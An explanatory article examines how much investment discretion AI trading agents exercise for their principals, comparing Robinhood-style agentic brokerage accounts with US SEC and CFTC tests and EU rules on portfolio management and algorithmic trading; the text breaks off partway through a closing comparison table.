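# Measuring How Much Discretion an AI Agent Exercises for Its Principal

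## What it means for an AI agent to have discretion

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone through software tools. It can place an order, pay for a purchase or send a letter, while a plain chatbot can only write about these things. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. No principal spells out every detail, so the agent has to make some choices itself. Its discretion is the room to choose that its instructions leave open. Securities lawyers already deal with discretion in human brokers. A broker who carries out a customer's orders has different legal duties from a professional who decides what the customer should own, and the boundary between them depends partly on who makes the choices. In 2026 retail brokerages began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, which raises the same boundary question for software.

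### Three instructions for one account

Take a brokerage account that holds $10,000, with an AI agent able to trade in it. Its owner could type any of these instructions:

- Buy 10 shares of Ford today.
- Buy dividend stocks, spending at most $5,000 in all and $500 on any one company.
- Grow this $10,000.

The owner has decided nearly everything about the Ford order: the company, the number of shares, and the day. The agent still chooses the hour and whether to place a market order, which takes the going price, or a limit order, which goes through only at a stated price or better. If it places a limit order, it also has to set that price. On a calm day, these choices make a difference of a few cents a share.

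The dividend instruction leaves the agent much more discretion. Hundreds of American companies pay dividends, and an agent that spends the full $5,000 must choose at least ten of them. It must also decide what the owner means by a dividend stock, which could be a company with thirty years of steady payments or one whose yield looks high only because its share price has just collapsed. The owner wrote "buy" and never mentioned selling, so if one of the companies later cuts its dividend, the agent can keep the shares, ask the owner, or assume it is allowed to sell.

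An agent told to "grow this $10,000" has been given a sum and a goal. The agent decides how long to invest, how much loss to risk, what to buy, when to sell and how often to trade. It could put everything into an index fund and leave it there, or trade every hour, and either would be consistent with the instruction.

A mandate is a principal's standing instruction together with its limits. The dividend instruction is a small mandate with two limits in dollars. A delegated decision is a single choice that the principal leaves to the agent. When the owner chose Ford and the agent chose to buy it at a quarter past two, the timing was a delegated decision. Each company the agent chose for the dividend portfolio represents at least one delegated decision, and each company it considered and passed over arguably does too, so counting delegated decisions requires rules about what to include.

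This also applies to purchases other than shares. When Robinhood (2026), a US retail brokerage, launched a credit card for AI agents, its suggested uses included buying a particular new sneaker in the customer's size once the price fell below $300, and buying a durable, five-star dog toy for no more than $30. The agent has little to choose except the shop when buying the sneaker, but it has to decide which dog toy to buy.

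### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a model could do if someone asked, and it doesn't change how much discretion an instruction gives. All three instructions can go to the same model with the same tools. Even the strongest model on the market, told to buy 10 shares of Ford, can decide only the details of the order, while a weak model told to grow $10,000 can decide what to do with the whole account. Capability does affect how an agent uses its discretion, since a weak model might buy one fund and stop where a strong one would compare hundreds of companies first.

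Autonomy, meaning operation without a person present, also differs from discretion. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample prompt to buy $100 of an invented stock, ROAR, every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. A short fixed script could do that unattended for months, spending thousands of dollars while deciding almost nothing. The prompt leaves some details open, such as whether "a day" runs from the previous close or over any 24 hours, and what happens when the cash runs out, but the programmer settles these when writing the script. In another sample prompt, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Even if the customer watched the whole process, the agent would still have picked the companies.

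The two properties matter most in combination. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees testing an in-app agent, allowed testers to schedule automations that ran as often as once a minute and placed one or more trades on each run. A regular US trading session lasts 390 minutes, so an automation could run 390 times a day. An agent following the ROAR rule would check the price on each run but be delegated almost no decisions, while one given the growth instruction could choose each time whether to trade or leave the portfolio alone.

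### How a retail agentic account works

Robinhood opened its trading platform to outside agents on May 27, 2026. The customer supplies the agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and connects it by adding a Robinhood link to the AI program and logging in. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use external apps and services. The customer then opens a dedicated agentic account and moves money into it.

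From then on the agent works by calling tools. In June 2026 Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten. Seven only look up information, such as positions, past orders, or live prices for up to 20 stocks at a time. One simulates an order and returns warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an order. An agent with the growth instruction might fetch prices, compare companies, simulate an order, and place it. The customer then gets a phone notification and an entry in an activity feed. The order looks the same whether the customer or the agent thought of the company.

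The agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the agentic one. This restriction protects the rest of the customer's savings but does little to narrow the agent's choices inside that account. Without further instructions, an agent with $500 can lose less than one with $50,000 but has roughly the same freedom to choose.

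The approval step has changed since the launch. In May, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but an agent told not to ask would trade without the customer's confirmation. In late September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside Robinhood's own app on a model the customer picks from a menu. The customer must approve each trade by default but can turn this requirement off at any time. The comparison site Finder noted in November that approvals were still rolling out for outside agents, which by then could trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares. Robinhood's older assistant, Cortex, had much less discretion. Under its terms in early 2026, Cortex could fill in an order ticket, but the customer had to tap the final button before any trade went through.

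By September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described the agents as "transacting" that often, but the company's figure covers every use of a tool, including price look-ups. It comes to about 200 uses per customer per day and does not show how many trades the agents placed or how many of those trades they chose. According to Roberts, eToro, Public and Coinbase have opened up to agents in the same way.

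### Granted and exercised discretion

Robinhood tells customers in its terms, "When you use an AI agent to place orders, all investment decisions are yours," and customers also assume all the risk of the agent's trades. Further down, in the disclosures, it describes the product as a way "to automate investment decisions and order placement". The two statements are compatible if the first is about who is responsible for a decision and the second is about who or what makes it.

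Granted discretion is the choices an agent has authority to make, as written in its mandate, settings or contract. Exercised discretion is the choices the agent actually determines, whether or not it has authority to make them.

An agent can exercise much less discretion than its principal grants it. In July 2026 a Robinhood vice president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agentic accounts mainly for research rather than trading. An agent that has authority over a customer's whole balance but never places an order has used little of the wide discretion it was granted.

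An agent can also exercise more discretion than its principal granted. If it misreads the $500 cap and puts $800 into one company, it has made a decision its principal had reserved. Robinhood warns customers that agents do misinterpret instructions. Less obviously, an agent can exceed its discretion even when approvals are switched on and the customer formally decides every trade. If the customer approves each one with no means of judging it, the agent has in effect chosen the portfolio. Courts have dealt with human brokers who ran accounts this way.

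The contract is a poor guide to how much discretion the agent exercised, because its wording is the same whatever the instruction. It assigns all investment decisions to the customer, whether the customer ordered 10 shares of Ford or typed "Grow this $10,000". To find out how much discretion the agent exercised, someone has to compare the instruction with what the agent did. Robinhood has said its support staff can make that comparison when a trade "looks off", but it is unclear how much of the conversation they can see when the agent runs on another company's software.

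### Brokers and investment advisers

A broker carries out securities trades for customers, who traditionally pay a commission on each trade. Most brokerage firms are broker-dealers, which also trade for themselves. An investment adviser is a person or firm paid to give advice about securities, often through a yearly percentage of the money under its care. Many advisers also manage the money, choosing investments without asking the client each time.

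In the United States, investment advisers are regulated under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Throughout the relationship, they owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty to act in the client's interest. A broker-dealer's duties are more closely tied to particular transactions. When it recommends an investment to a retail customer, it must meet Regulation Best Interest, a standard of conduct that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, but it generally has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards unless it has agreed to.

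The difference comes from how much the customer relies on another person's judgment. A customer who has decided on Ford needs someone to buy the shares at a fair price and keep them safe, and can check fairly easily whether that happened. A customer who hands over $10,000 to be invested often cannot tell good judgment from bad until years later, and may be dealing with someone who profits from the wrong choice. A broker on commission, for example, earns more by trading more. Brokers do give advice, but they can stay outside the 1940 Act if the advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and earns them no special compensation.

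Robinhood owns both a broker-dealer, Robinhood Financial, and a registered investment adviser, Robinhood Asset Management, which manages portfolios for a fee. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists a customer agreement for the first and a separate advisory agreement for the second. The agentic account is a type of "self-directed" brokerage account. In its *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary Responses to "Conversation Starters"* (2020), Robinhood recommended self-directed brokerage to people who want no advice or monitoring and make all their own investment decisions. The owner who typed the Ford order fits that description, but the owner who typed "Grow this $10,000" does not obviously fit it. That second owner could have given the same instruction to Robinhood's advisory arm, which would then have owed a fiduciary duty.

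According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not giving financial advice, and that a customer who uses one is much like someone asking the internet or a friend. This is partly right, since the customer chooses the model, writes the instruction, sets the limits and can disconnect the agent, and Robinhood does not influence what an outside agent's model proposes. The comparison fits best when the customer asks research questions, because an agent that places trades without asking is doing more than answering a question. It is also weaker for the in-app agents, where Robinhood picks the menu of models and builds the tools, although *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for those agents, repeats the disclaimer that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. The employee testing terms rest on a different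 argument, that the agent only carries out strategies the user has configured and authorised. That describes the ROAR rule fairly, but not the growth instruction, which leaves the agent to come up with a strategy itself.

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, leaves open whether a fully autonomous system that recommends or places trades for a retail user is giving investment advice under the 1940 Act and, if so, whether the adviser is the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers think the SEC may have to answer case by case. Members of Congress sent the SEC their own questions in a June 2026 letter.

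Answering that question requires knowing how much the agent decided in the case at hand. The Ford order is plainly a broker's work and the growth instruction looks like an adviser's, but the dividend instruction could be either, and many real mandates will resemble it. Can we measure an agent's discretion by how often it decides, how wide its choices are, whether its principal can stop or undo them, and whether the principal's approval is meaningful?

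## The SEC's test for when a broker's discretion becomes advice

The SEC has a test for when a broker has taken over enough of a customer's decisions to count as an investment adviser. American law has no general measure of discretion, and this is the legal test closest to the problem of sorting AI agents' mandates. It starts from section 202(a)(11)(C) of the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC explained how it reads that clause in the Federal Register (2019), in Release IA-5249.

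### The two conditions

The Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Compensation includes any economic benefit, even an ordinary commission, so this definition alone would cover nearly every stockbroker who recommends a share. Subsection (C) of the Act's list of exclusions therefore exempts brokers and dealers, but only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no "special compensation" for it.

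The wording reflects how brokers worked in 1940. Customers who paid fixed commissions also received market letters, company analyses, tax information and chart reading (predicting prices from past price patterns) at no separate charge. Some firms ran advisory departments that charged a fee, as independent investment counsellors did. According to the SEC, Congress wanted to regulate advice sold for a fee and leave advice that came with a commission to the existing rules for brokers.

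The condition about pay is the simpler one. The main appeals case is the Tenth Circuit's *Thomas v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2011). Jeffrey Laxton, a MetLife representative, reviewed Robert and Amanda Thomas's finances in 2001 and advised them on how to divide their retirement savings, and MetLife paid him nothing for it. After the couple had a child in 2003, he advised them to buy a variable life insurance policy, and MetLife paid him $500 when they did. The Thomases sued, arguing that he was an investment adviser and should have told them how strong his incentives were to sell MetLife's own products.

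The judges held that pay is special only if the broker receives it specifically for advice and in a form other than a commission or similar payment for a sale. Laxton's $500 depended on the sale, so it did not count. The SEC likewise looks for "a clearly definable charge for investment advice". By that standard, a monthly fee for an AI agent's stock picks would probably be special compensation, however little freedom the agent had. But a broker that earned money only from trades would meet this condition even if its agent ran the whole account, because discretion matters only under the other condition.

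### What "solely incidental" means

In 2019 the SEC wrote that a broker's advice is solely incidental if the broker gives it in connection with its primary business of effecting securities transactions (carrying out trades) and the advice is reasonably related to that business. A firm can fail the test if its primary business is advice or if its advice has too little to do with the trades. To decide, the SEC looks at the firm's business, the particular service and the firm's relationship with the customer.

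The Thomases argued instead that advice stops being incidental once it becomes a large or important part of what the broker does. They had evidence that MetLife required its representatives to advise potential customers as a way of selling policies. The Tenth Circuit took that evidence as true and still ruled for MetLife, because selling the policy was the main object of the transaction and the advice was closely tied to the sale. The judges refused to weigh the advice itself because, if "incidental" simply meant minor, the word "solely" would add nothing to the phrase and courts would have to work out "how much advice is too much".

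The second reason is weaker for an AI agent, which can keep a complete log of what it proposed and what it bought. But better records don't affect the first reason, which is based on the wording of the statute.

The SEC had made a more practical argument in 2005, against critics who wanted the exclusion to cover only occasional advice. Under that limit, a customer could turn a broker into an adviser by seeking reassurance before every trade. Other critics wanted to limit brokers to advice about specific transactions, but then a broker could not tell a customer to stay out of the market. In 2019 the SEC again concluded that advice can be frequent and important to the customer and still be incidental.

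The amount of advice can still matter. The Tenth Circuit added that advice must not overtake the sale as the primary goal of the transaction or as the broker's primary business. Checking this requires comparing the advice with the sale, so the court limited the measuring problem to extreme cases but did not eliminate it.

### How discretion became part of the test

From 1978 the SEC's staff applied the Act to a broker's discretionary accounts only if nearly all of that broker's accounts were discretionary. In April 2005 the Commission adopted a rule that applied to each account separately. A broker with investment discretion over an account would be an adviser for that account, even if the broker earned only commissions and had no other discretionary accounts. The rule made an exception for temporary or limited discretion.

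The SEC reasoned that a broker who gives advice leaves the decision to the customer, while a broker with discretion both forms the opinion and acts on it, an authority it called "qualitatively distinct" from advice. The law firm Morgan Lewis objected that Congress must have known in 1940 that brokers ran discretionary accounts for commissions, yet had not called them advisers. The SEC answered that the New York Stock Exchange had been restricting such accounts since 1930, and that courts and respected brokerage firms viewed them with suspicion. It could not conclude that Congress had considered discretion part of ordinary brokerage.

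The 2005 rule also allowed brokers to charge fees instead of commissions without becoming advisers. In *Financial Planning Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the SEC had no power to allow this, because Congress had excluded only brokers who receive no special compensation. The court struck down the whole rule, including its discretion test, without finding anything wrong with that test. The SEC proposed to reinstate its reading of "solely incidental" that September, and in 2019 it issued a broadly similar interpretation.

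An interpretation carries less weight than a rule. The Tenth Circuit had treated the SEC's earlier position as only persuasive because the agency had not put it into a binding rule, and the SEC acknowledged in 2019 that its new interpretation created no new legal obligations. *Petition for a Rulemaking to Finalize Proposed Interpretive Rule* (2021), from XY Planning Network, an organisation of financial planners, asked the SEC to withdraw the 2019 interpretation, among other requests.

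### Who exercises investment discretion

For its definition of discretion, the SEC turned to another statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under section 3(a)(35), a person exercises "investment discretion" over an account if, directly or indirectly, that person does any one of these things:

- (A) has authority to determine which securities or other property the account will buy or sell;
- (B) makes those decisions, "even though some other person may have responsibility for such investment decisions";
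- (C) otherwise influences the account's purchases and sales in a way that the SEC has decided, by rule, should bring the person under the Exchange Act.

Limb (A) covers granted discretion, which a reader can usually check against the mandate. Limb (B) covers exercised discretion and matters more for AI agents, because contracts like Robinhood's assign every investment decision to the customer. Under limb (B), that clause does not settle who exercised discretion, because the customer can be responsible for a decision that somebody else made.

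But limb (B) applies only to a "person", and software is not legally a person. When a customer connects another company's agent, the brokerage can reply that nobody on its staff chose anything. The Husch Blackwell lawyers left open whether some other firm made the choice through the agent.

The SEC describes unlimited discretion as the ability or authority to buy and sell for a customer without consulting the customer. In the SEC's view, such discretion is "so comprehensive and continuous" that the broker's advice is no longer incidental to trading. The trades become a way to carry out the broker's own plan for the account.

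People who sent comments to the SEC agreed that unlimited discretion should count as advice, but they disagreed about anything less. Several wanted all discretion to count, and the fund manager Invesco wrote that even temporary discretion should. The Financial Planning Coalition suggested section 3(a)(35) as a guide, because it focuses on how much control an intermediary has over another person's money.

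A rule that any discretion is advice would be far easier to apply, and it would remove the temptation to describe a broad mandate as a narrow one. But it would, oddly, make a broker an adviser for waiting an hour for a better price on an order for 10 shares of Ford. A broker who phoned the customer first would not be an adviser, though the better price might disappear during the call. The SEC recognised that such delays could hurt customers. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, argued that some temporary or limited discretion, such as choosing a price, is not managerial in the way that running an account is. The SEC largely agreed.

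### Seven kinds of limited discretion

A broker can therefore have some discretion and remain a broker, if the customer has limited that discretion in time, scope or some other way and it is not comprehensive and continuous. The SEC gave seven examples in the Federal Register. For each one, the table shows what the customer has decided and what the broker still chooses.

| What the broker may do | What the customer has settled | What remains open |
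|---|---|---|
| Choose the price or time of an order | The security and the quantity | Price and time |
| Trade on an isolated or infrequent basis while the customer is unavailable for a limited period | The security, or at least its type | Whether and when to trade, and sometimes which security |
| Manage cash, for example by exchanging one money market fund for another | The purpose: the money stays in cash or something close to it | Which fund or cash equivalent, and when |
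| Buy or sell to meet margin requirements (the collateral for borrowed money) or other obligations that the customer has specified | The purpose | Which securities, and when |
| Sell specific bonds or other securities to realise a tax loss, and buy similar ones | The purpose, and what to sell | Which replacement to buy |
| Buy a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity | The rating and the maturity | Which issuer's bond |
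| Buy or sell a security, or a type of security, within specific parameters | The parameters | Everything else, which may include the security itself |

The Ford order matches the first example almost exactly. Under a strict reading of section 3(a)(35), it may not involve investment discretion at all, since the section is about what an account buys and sells, and the customer has already decided what to buy. The bond example gives the broker more discretion. Many companies and governments could have issued a bond with the specified rating and maturity, and the broker picks one, so choosing the security does not by itself make a broker an adviser. When the broker sells shares to meet a margin requirement, it may have the whole portfolio to choose from, but the purpose limits its discretion to the time it takes to raise the money.

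The dividend instruction, with its two spending caps, could fit only the last example, and whether it does depends on how specific "specific parameters" must be. "Grow this $10,000" fits none of the seven. In 2005 the SEC explained that limited discretion covers a transaction or a series of transactions and does not extend to setting the customer's investment objectives or policies. An agent with the growth instruction has to set those itself by deciding how much risk to take and for how long.

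The SEC described these examples only as "typically" consistent with the exclusion, and it considered each one standing alone. A broker with several of these powers over the same account could still fail the test, which depends on all the facts together. In the cash example, the SEC warned that rule changes in 2014 meant different money market funds could now carry different risks, and its staff planned to look again at brokers' discretion over them. A choice that hardly matters when the customer delegates it can later become a real investment decision, even if the mandate stays the same.

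The list dates from 2005, and the SEC made three changes to it in 2019. It extended the margin example to other obligations, such as a demand for more collateral, and the tax example from bonds to other securities. The old version also let a broker trade for customers who were away, for a period "not to exceed a few months". The SEC dropped those words, explaining that discretion lasting a few months might point to an advisory relationship, but it did not substitute a shorter period.

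"A few months" was the closest the list came to a numerical limit. Without it, a broker has to judge the length of an absence along with everything else. Length of time is also a poor guide to what an AI agent might do. At the once-a-minute pace in Robinhood's employee testing terms, an automation would run 1,950 times during its owner's week-long holiday. The holiday would be a limited period, but an agent that traded on even a tenth of those runs would not be acting on "an isolated or infrequent basis".

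### Periodic and continuous monitoring

A broker can also monitor an account without having authority to trade in it. The SEC decided that agreeing to do this in order to recommend changes does not by itself make the broker an adviser, though some commenters thought it did. A broker may agree to review an account at set times, such as every quarter, and tell the customer whether to buy, sell or hold, but continuous monitoring goes beyond what is incidental to trading. Each agreed review produces a recommendation that must meet Regulation Best Interest, even if the recommendation is to do nothing. If the broker reviews the account on its own initiative, without having agreed to do so, the SEC does not treat the review as account monitoring.

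The SEC declined to say where periodic monitoring ends. Quarterly reviews are acceptable and continuous ones are not, which leaves monthly, weekly and daily reviews to judgment. An agent that reconsiders a whole portfolio every minute is surely monitoring continuously in practice. An agent following the ROAR rule, which buys one stock after each 2% fall, also checks every minute, but only for an event the customer defined, much as a broker does with a limit order. It forms no opinion about what the customer should own. The SEC's guidance is about reviews that lead to a recommendation, so the purpose of an agent's checks matters more here than their frequency.

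Broad discretion also fails the SEC's test when it is used only on a periodic schedule. The SEC warned brokers against policies that let them trade on their own authority as part of a periodic review, unless that authority is temporary or limited. An agent that rearranges the whole portfolio as it sees fit once a quarter would fail the test, even though it acts on only four days a year.

### Why counting advice is not enough

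This makes the test hard to turn into a number. A broker who phones a customer every morning with a recommendation, which the customer accepts or rejects, makes about 250 recommendations a year and can still be a broker. A broker with standing authority over a customer's whole account is an adviser, even with only two trades a year. Counting recommendations would wrongly rank the first broker as exercising more discretion.

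Counting delegated decisions works better for this pair. The first broker has made none, assuming the customer really considers each recommendation, and the second has made at least two. But the count is misleading in other cases. A broker who carries out 500 orders and chooses when to execute each one has made 500 delegated decisions, all of which fall under the SEC's first example. A useful measure would also have to record what each decision determined.

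"Continuous" is harder still to count, because it describes how long the authority lasts, not how often anyone uses it. The second broker could have sold the customer's shares on any day of the year, and any decision to keep them would not show up as a trade. Frequency does matter in parts of the test. For example, the SEC expects a broker who stands in for an absent customer to trade infrequently, though it will not judge advice by how often the broker gives it.

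The SEC had no measurements of how much discretionary service brokers were providing. It asked for data in 2018 and received none. It believed that few if any brokers relied on the exclusion for accounts where they had more than temporary or limited discretion. Firms could also avoid the hard cases by registering as both broker and adviser and treating the doubtful accounts as advisory. At the end of 2018, 363 of the 3,764 registered broker-dealers had both registrations with the SEC, but they held over 90 million of the industry's 140 million customer accounts.

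### The test as a series of questions

The SEC's test can be arranged as yes-or-no questions about one firm and one account, though the SEC did not set it out as a checklist. Questions marked "judgment" depend on all the circumstances.

1. Is the firm in the business of advising others about securities, for compensation of any kind? If not, it is not an investment adviser.
2. Is it a broker or dealer? If not, it cannot use this exclusion.
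3. Does it receive special compensation for advice, or make a separate contract to provide it? If so, the exclusion is not available.
4. Is effecting securities transactions its primary business? If not, the exclusion is not available. (Judgment.)
5. Does it exercise investment discretion over the account, either because it has authority to decide what to buy and sell or because it in fact decides? If not, go to question 8. (The mandate usually answers the first half. The second half is a matter of judgment when the customer formally made the decisions.)
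6. Is that discretion unlimited, so that the firm can trade throughout the account without consulting the customer? If so, the exclusion is not available.
7. Is the discretion temporary or limited, and does it lack a comprehensive and continuous character? If not, the exclusion is not available. (Judgment, although any one of the seven examples will normally pass.)
8. Has the firm agreed to monitor the account continuously? If so, the exclusion is not available. (Judgment, when the reviews are periodic but frequent.)
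9. Does the firm give its advice in connection with effecting trades, and is the advice reasonably related to them? If so, the firm stays outside the Advisers Act for this account. If not, it is an investment adviser. (Judgment.)

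## How regulators classify trades placed by software

The solely incidental test can protect only a broker or dealer. A company that builds AI models and leaves the trading to others is neither, so if its agent picks shares for customers, it needs another way to stay outside the Advisers Act. The most likely one is an exclusion that Congress wrote for newspapers and newsletters. After some newsletters began sending their picks straight to subscribers' brokers, judges had to decide whether that made the publisher an adviser.

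### The publisher's exclusion

Section 202(a)(11)(D) of the Act excludes the publisher of any genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had run a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him.

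The Court ruled for Lowe. It read the exclusion as covering impersonal advice, meaning advice that is not tailored to any one client's circumstances. The publication must also contain genuine commentary rather than stock promotion, and it must come out regularly, not only in response to market events. Lowe told his readers which shares to buy, so making specific recommendations does not turn a publisher into an adviser, though having a personal relationship with the client can.

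A chatbot that explains dividend stocks in much the same way to everyone is something like a publication. An agent connected to a brokerage account is much less like one, since it can read the customer's balances and positions before choosing a trade, and it may act because a price has just moved. In *Lowe*, the Court looked at what passed between the publisher and the subscribers, and an agent's output differs from one account to the next. This weakens the argument its developer could make that it sells everyone the same model and that customers supply the personal details themselves.

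### When the subscriber stops placing the trades

*SEC v. Terry's Tips* (2006), a federal case in Vermont, concerned a newsletter that recommended options trades. Subscribers could choose which trades to place themselves, or sign up for auto-trading, which authorised a broker to carry out the recommendations without checking with them first. The SEC sued the company as an unregistered investment adviser, and the court refused to dismiss the case. It reasoned that the publisher effectively had investment discretion over the auto-trading accounts, and that the publisher's exclusion does not cover such discretion. The judge had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding about what the company did.

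In the same year the SEC settled a similar case against Weiss Research, another newsletter publisher whose picks were automatically traded by brokers. In their guide to auto-trading, SEC staff tell investors to check whether the people behind such a programme have registered.

Two Terry's Tips subscribers could receive identical picks on the same morning. If one decided on each trade and the other had delegated that decision to the publisher, only the second had given the publisher discretion. This makes auto-trading the closest American precedent for an AI agent that trades without asking. It also weakens the argument that an agent's trades are the customer's own because the customer chose the agent and can disconnect it. Auto-trading subscribers had also chosen their newsletter and could leave it, but the publisher still picked their trades.

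The precedent fits AI developers less well in one respect. A newsletter's staff write each recommendation and know that brokers will act on it, whereas nobody at an AI company picks a stock for a particular customer or necessarily knows that the model is trading. The precedent also has no bearing on the ROAR rule, where the customer alone decided what to buy and when.

### Directing a futures account

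In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates people who give paid advice about futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. These commodity trading advisors generally have to register. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal court in Washington held that the CFTC could not constitutionally require publishers to register if they gave only impersonal advice in books, newsletters and software. The CFTC responded in 2000 with Rule 4.14(a)(9), which exempts advisors from registration if they do not direct clients' accounts or tailor their advice to particular clients.

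Under Rule 4.10(f), a person directs an account if an agreement authorises them to cause trades in it "without the client's specific authorization". This threshold is lower than the SEC's because the rule makes no exception for temporary or limited discretion.

Rule 4.10(f) does not define how specific the authorisation must be, but Rule 166.2, which covers futures brokers, defines a trade as specifically authorised if the customer specifies the precise contract and the exact amount. Neither that definition nor section 3(a)(35) lists price or time. An owner who types "buy one December gold contract today" has therefore specifically authorised the trade, although the agent picks the minute. "Grow this $10,000" does not specifically authorise any trade. "Buy one December gold contract after every 2% fall" is less clear, because the owner has fixed the contract and the size of each purchase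 but not the number of purchases.

Rule 4.10(f) refers to agreements, so it is a test of granted discretion. It has no counterpart to limb (B) of section 3(a)(35), which covers exercised discretion. An adviser with no written authority would not be directing the account even if the client accepted every suggestion, though it could still lose the exemption by tailoring its advice. Retail agents may soon come within these rules, since Robinhood said at its May launch that futures support was coming.

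### Copy trading in Europe

European Union law treats a firm as a portfolio manager if it manages clients' investments under a mandate "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". Portfolio managers need a licence and must check that what they buy suits the client. In a supervisory briefing of March 2023, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, applied the definition to copy trading, where a client picks another trader on a platform and the platform repeats that trader's deals in the client's account.

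ESMA classifies these platforms by whether the client has to do anything before each trade. If the platform copies trades automatically, it is providing portfolio management. If the client must act each time, the platform is providing another service, which may be investment advice if the platform presents the trade as suitable for that client, or just order handling. Such a briefing is guidance for national regulators on supervising firms and does not change the law, but they can apply its test by trying out the product.

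Under this test, changing one setting can move an account traded by an AI agent from one category to another. Customers who use Robinhood's in-app agents can choose whether the agent must ask for approval before each trade. If ESMA's reading covered that product, turning approvals off would make the service portfolio management, even though the agent, the mandate and the money stayed the same. A firm would have to decide whether to check suitability when the customer opens the account or only when the customer turns approvals off.

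The line is also a poor indicator of what the client delegated. The ROAR rule runs without the customer acting before each purchase, but it leaves no decisions to anyone else, so it is hard to call it discretionary management. A client who copies another trader, by contrast, has handed over the choice of investments.

Perhaps few customers will keep approving every trade. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reported that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that it was unrealistic for a person to review or approve automated actions at the speed of agentic trading. If she is right, more of these services will count as portfolio management under ESMA's distinction.

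### Algorithmic trading in Europe

EU law has a second category, algorithmic trading, which an AI agent can fall into with much less discretion. It covers trading in which a computer automatically determines some parameter of an order, such as whether to place it, its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes an order along does not count. An agent that receives the Ford order and chooses to place it at a quarter past two has determined the timing, so the order could fit this definition even though the agent has hardly any discretion over the investments.

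The low threshold makes sense because the rules have a different purpose. They require investment firms that trade algorithmically to test their systems, limit their orders and be able to cancel all their orders at once. A program can flood an exchange with mistaken orders even if it only decides when to trade and not which companies' shares to trade.

In February 2026 ESMA published a briefing that covered "AI-based algorithmic trading systems". Adoni described it as the clearest direction so far from an EU regulator, but thought ESMA had not yet dealt seriously with agents. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer he interviewed, said existing algorithmic trading rules could cover agents that are allowed to set the price, quantity, timing or type of an order. She added that the EU's AI Act does not list algorithmic trading among its high-risk uses, though that could change. It is less clear which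 firm would have to comply. The duties fall on investment firms, and when a retail customer connects an outside agent, the broker can say that the customer is the one trading by algorithm.

### The SEC staff's statement on crypto interfaces

The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (April 13, 2026) sets out when the staff would not object to a company running a crypto trading interface without registering as a broker. It covers a narrow class of websites, browser extensions and apps. The user says what to buy or sell, how much and at what price, and the software turns this into code that a blockchain can process. The user then signs and sends the transaction from a self-custodial wallet, whose keys only the user has.

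The staff attached twelve conditions. Several of them limit the software's discretion:

- Users must be able to change any default setting for a transaction, such as how far the price may move before it goes through.
- The company may invite people to use the interface but may not solicit any specific trade.
- If the interface shows possible routes for a trade, it may not add comments such as "best price" or "most reliable".
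- The software may prepare instructions and show market data only by objective rules that the company has disclosed in advance and that outsiders can verify.
- Beyond the functions the staff described, the interface may not exercise "any control or discretion" over securities transactions or take part in decisions about them.

The relief does not cover companies that recommend investments, give advice, hold users' money, or take and route orders. Companies may charge users a fixed fee, which can be a percentage of each trade, but they may not take trade-dependent payments from anyone else.

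An interface may still come with default trading venues and settings, provided that the user can see how the company chose them and can change the settings. But it has less discretion than a broker, who may pick the issuer of a bond, while the interface may not even label one route the most reliable.

An AI agent might come close to meeting these conditions if its language model only translated an instruction such as "buy 10 tokens at this price" into code, though a company would have trouble showing that the model worked by objective rules that others could check. A model that chose the token would fail the condition on discretion, and probably the one on recommendations.

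The statement would not help most retail agents anyway. It covers crypto asset securities, including tokenised shares, but not ordinary shares in a brokerage account. It also deals only with broker registration, so a company that met every condition could still face a separate question under the Advisers Act. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* called it the clearest acknowledgment so far that software for user-directed crypto trades is not, by itself, a broker-dealer. Dechert, another law firm, cautioned that federal courts may not be as lenient as the staff and that state laws still apply.

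The staff's view has no legal force, and the SEC can withdraw it at any time. The view lapses in April 2031, five years after publication, unless the Commission acts first.

### How firms classify similar products

Brokerages have introduced AI agents without waiting for regulators. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported the June 11 launch of Coinbase for Agents, which lets customers connect an outside agent, much as Robinhood does. Coinbase described it alongside Coinbase Advisor, an agent inside its own app. Public, a US brokerage, has built agents into its platform, and the finance company SoFi launched an AI investing platform in June (Bacudo, 2026, *SoFi launches AI investing platform Composer by SoFi*). The table compares these products with Robinhood's two versions.

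| Product | Where the choice of trades comes from | What the customer does before a trade | How the firm presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer's instruction and another company's model | May approve it or let the agent trade alone | A third-party tool in a self-directed account |
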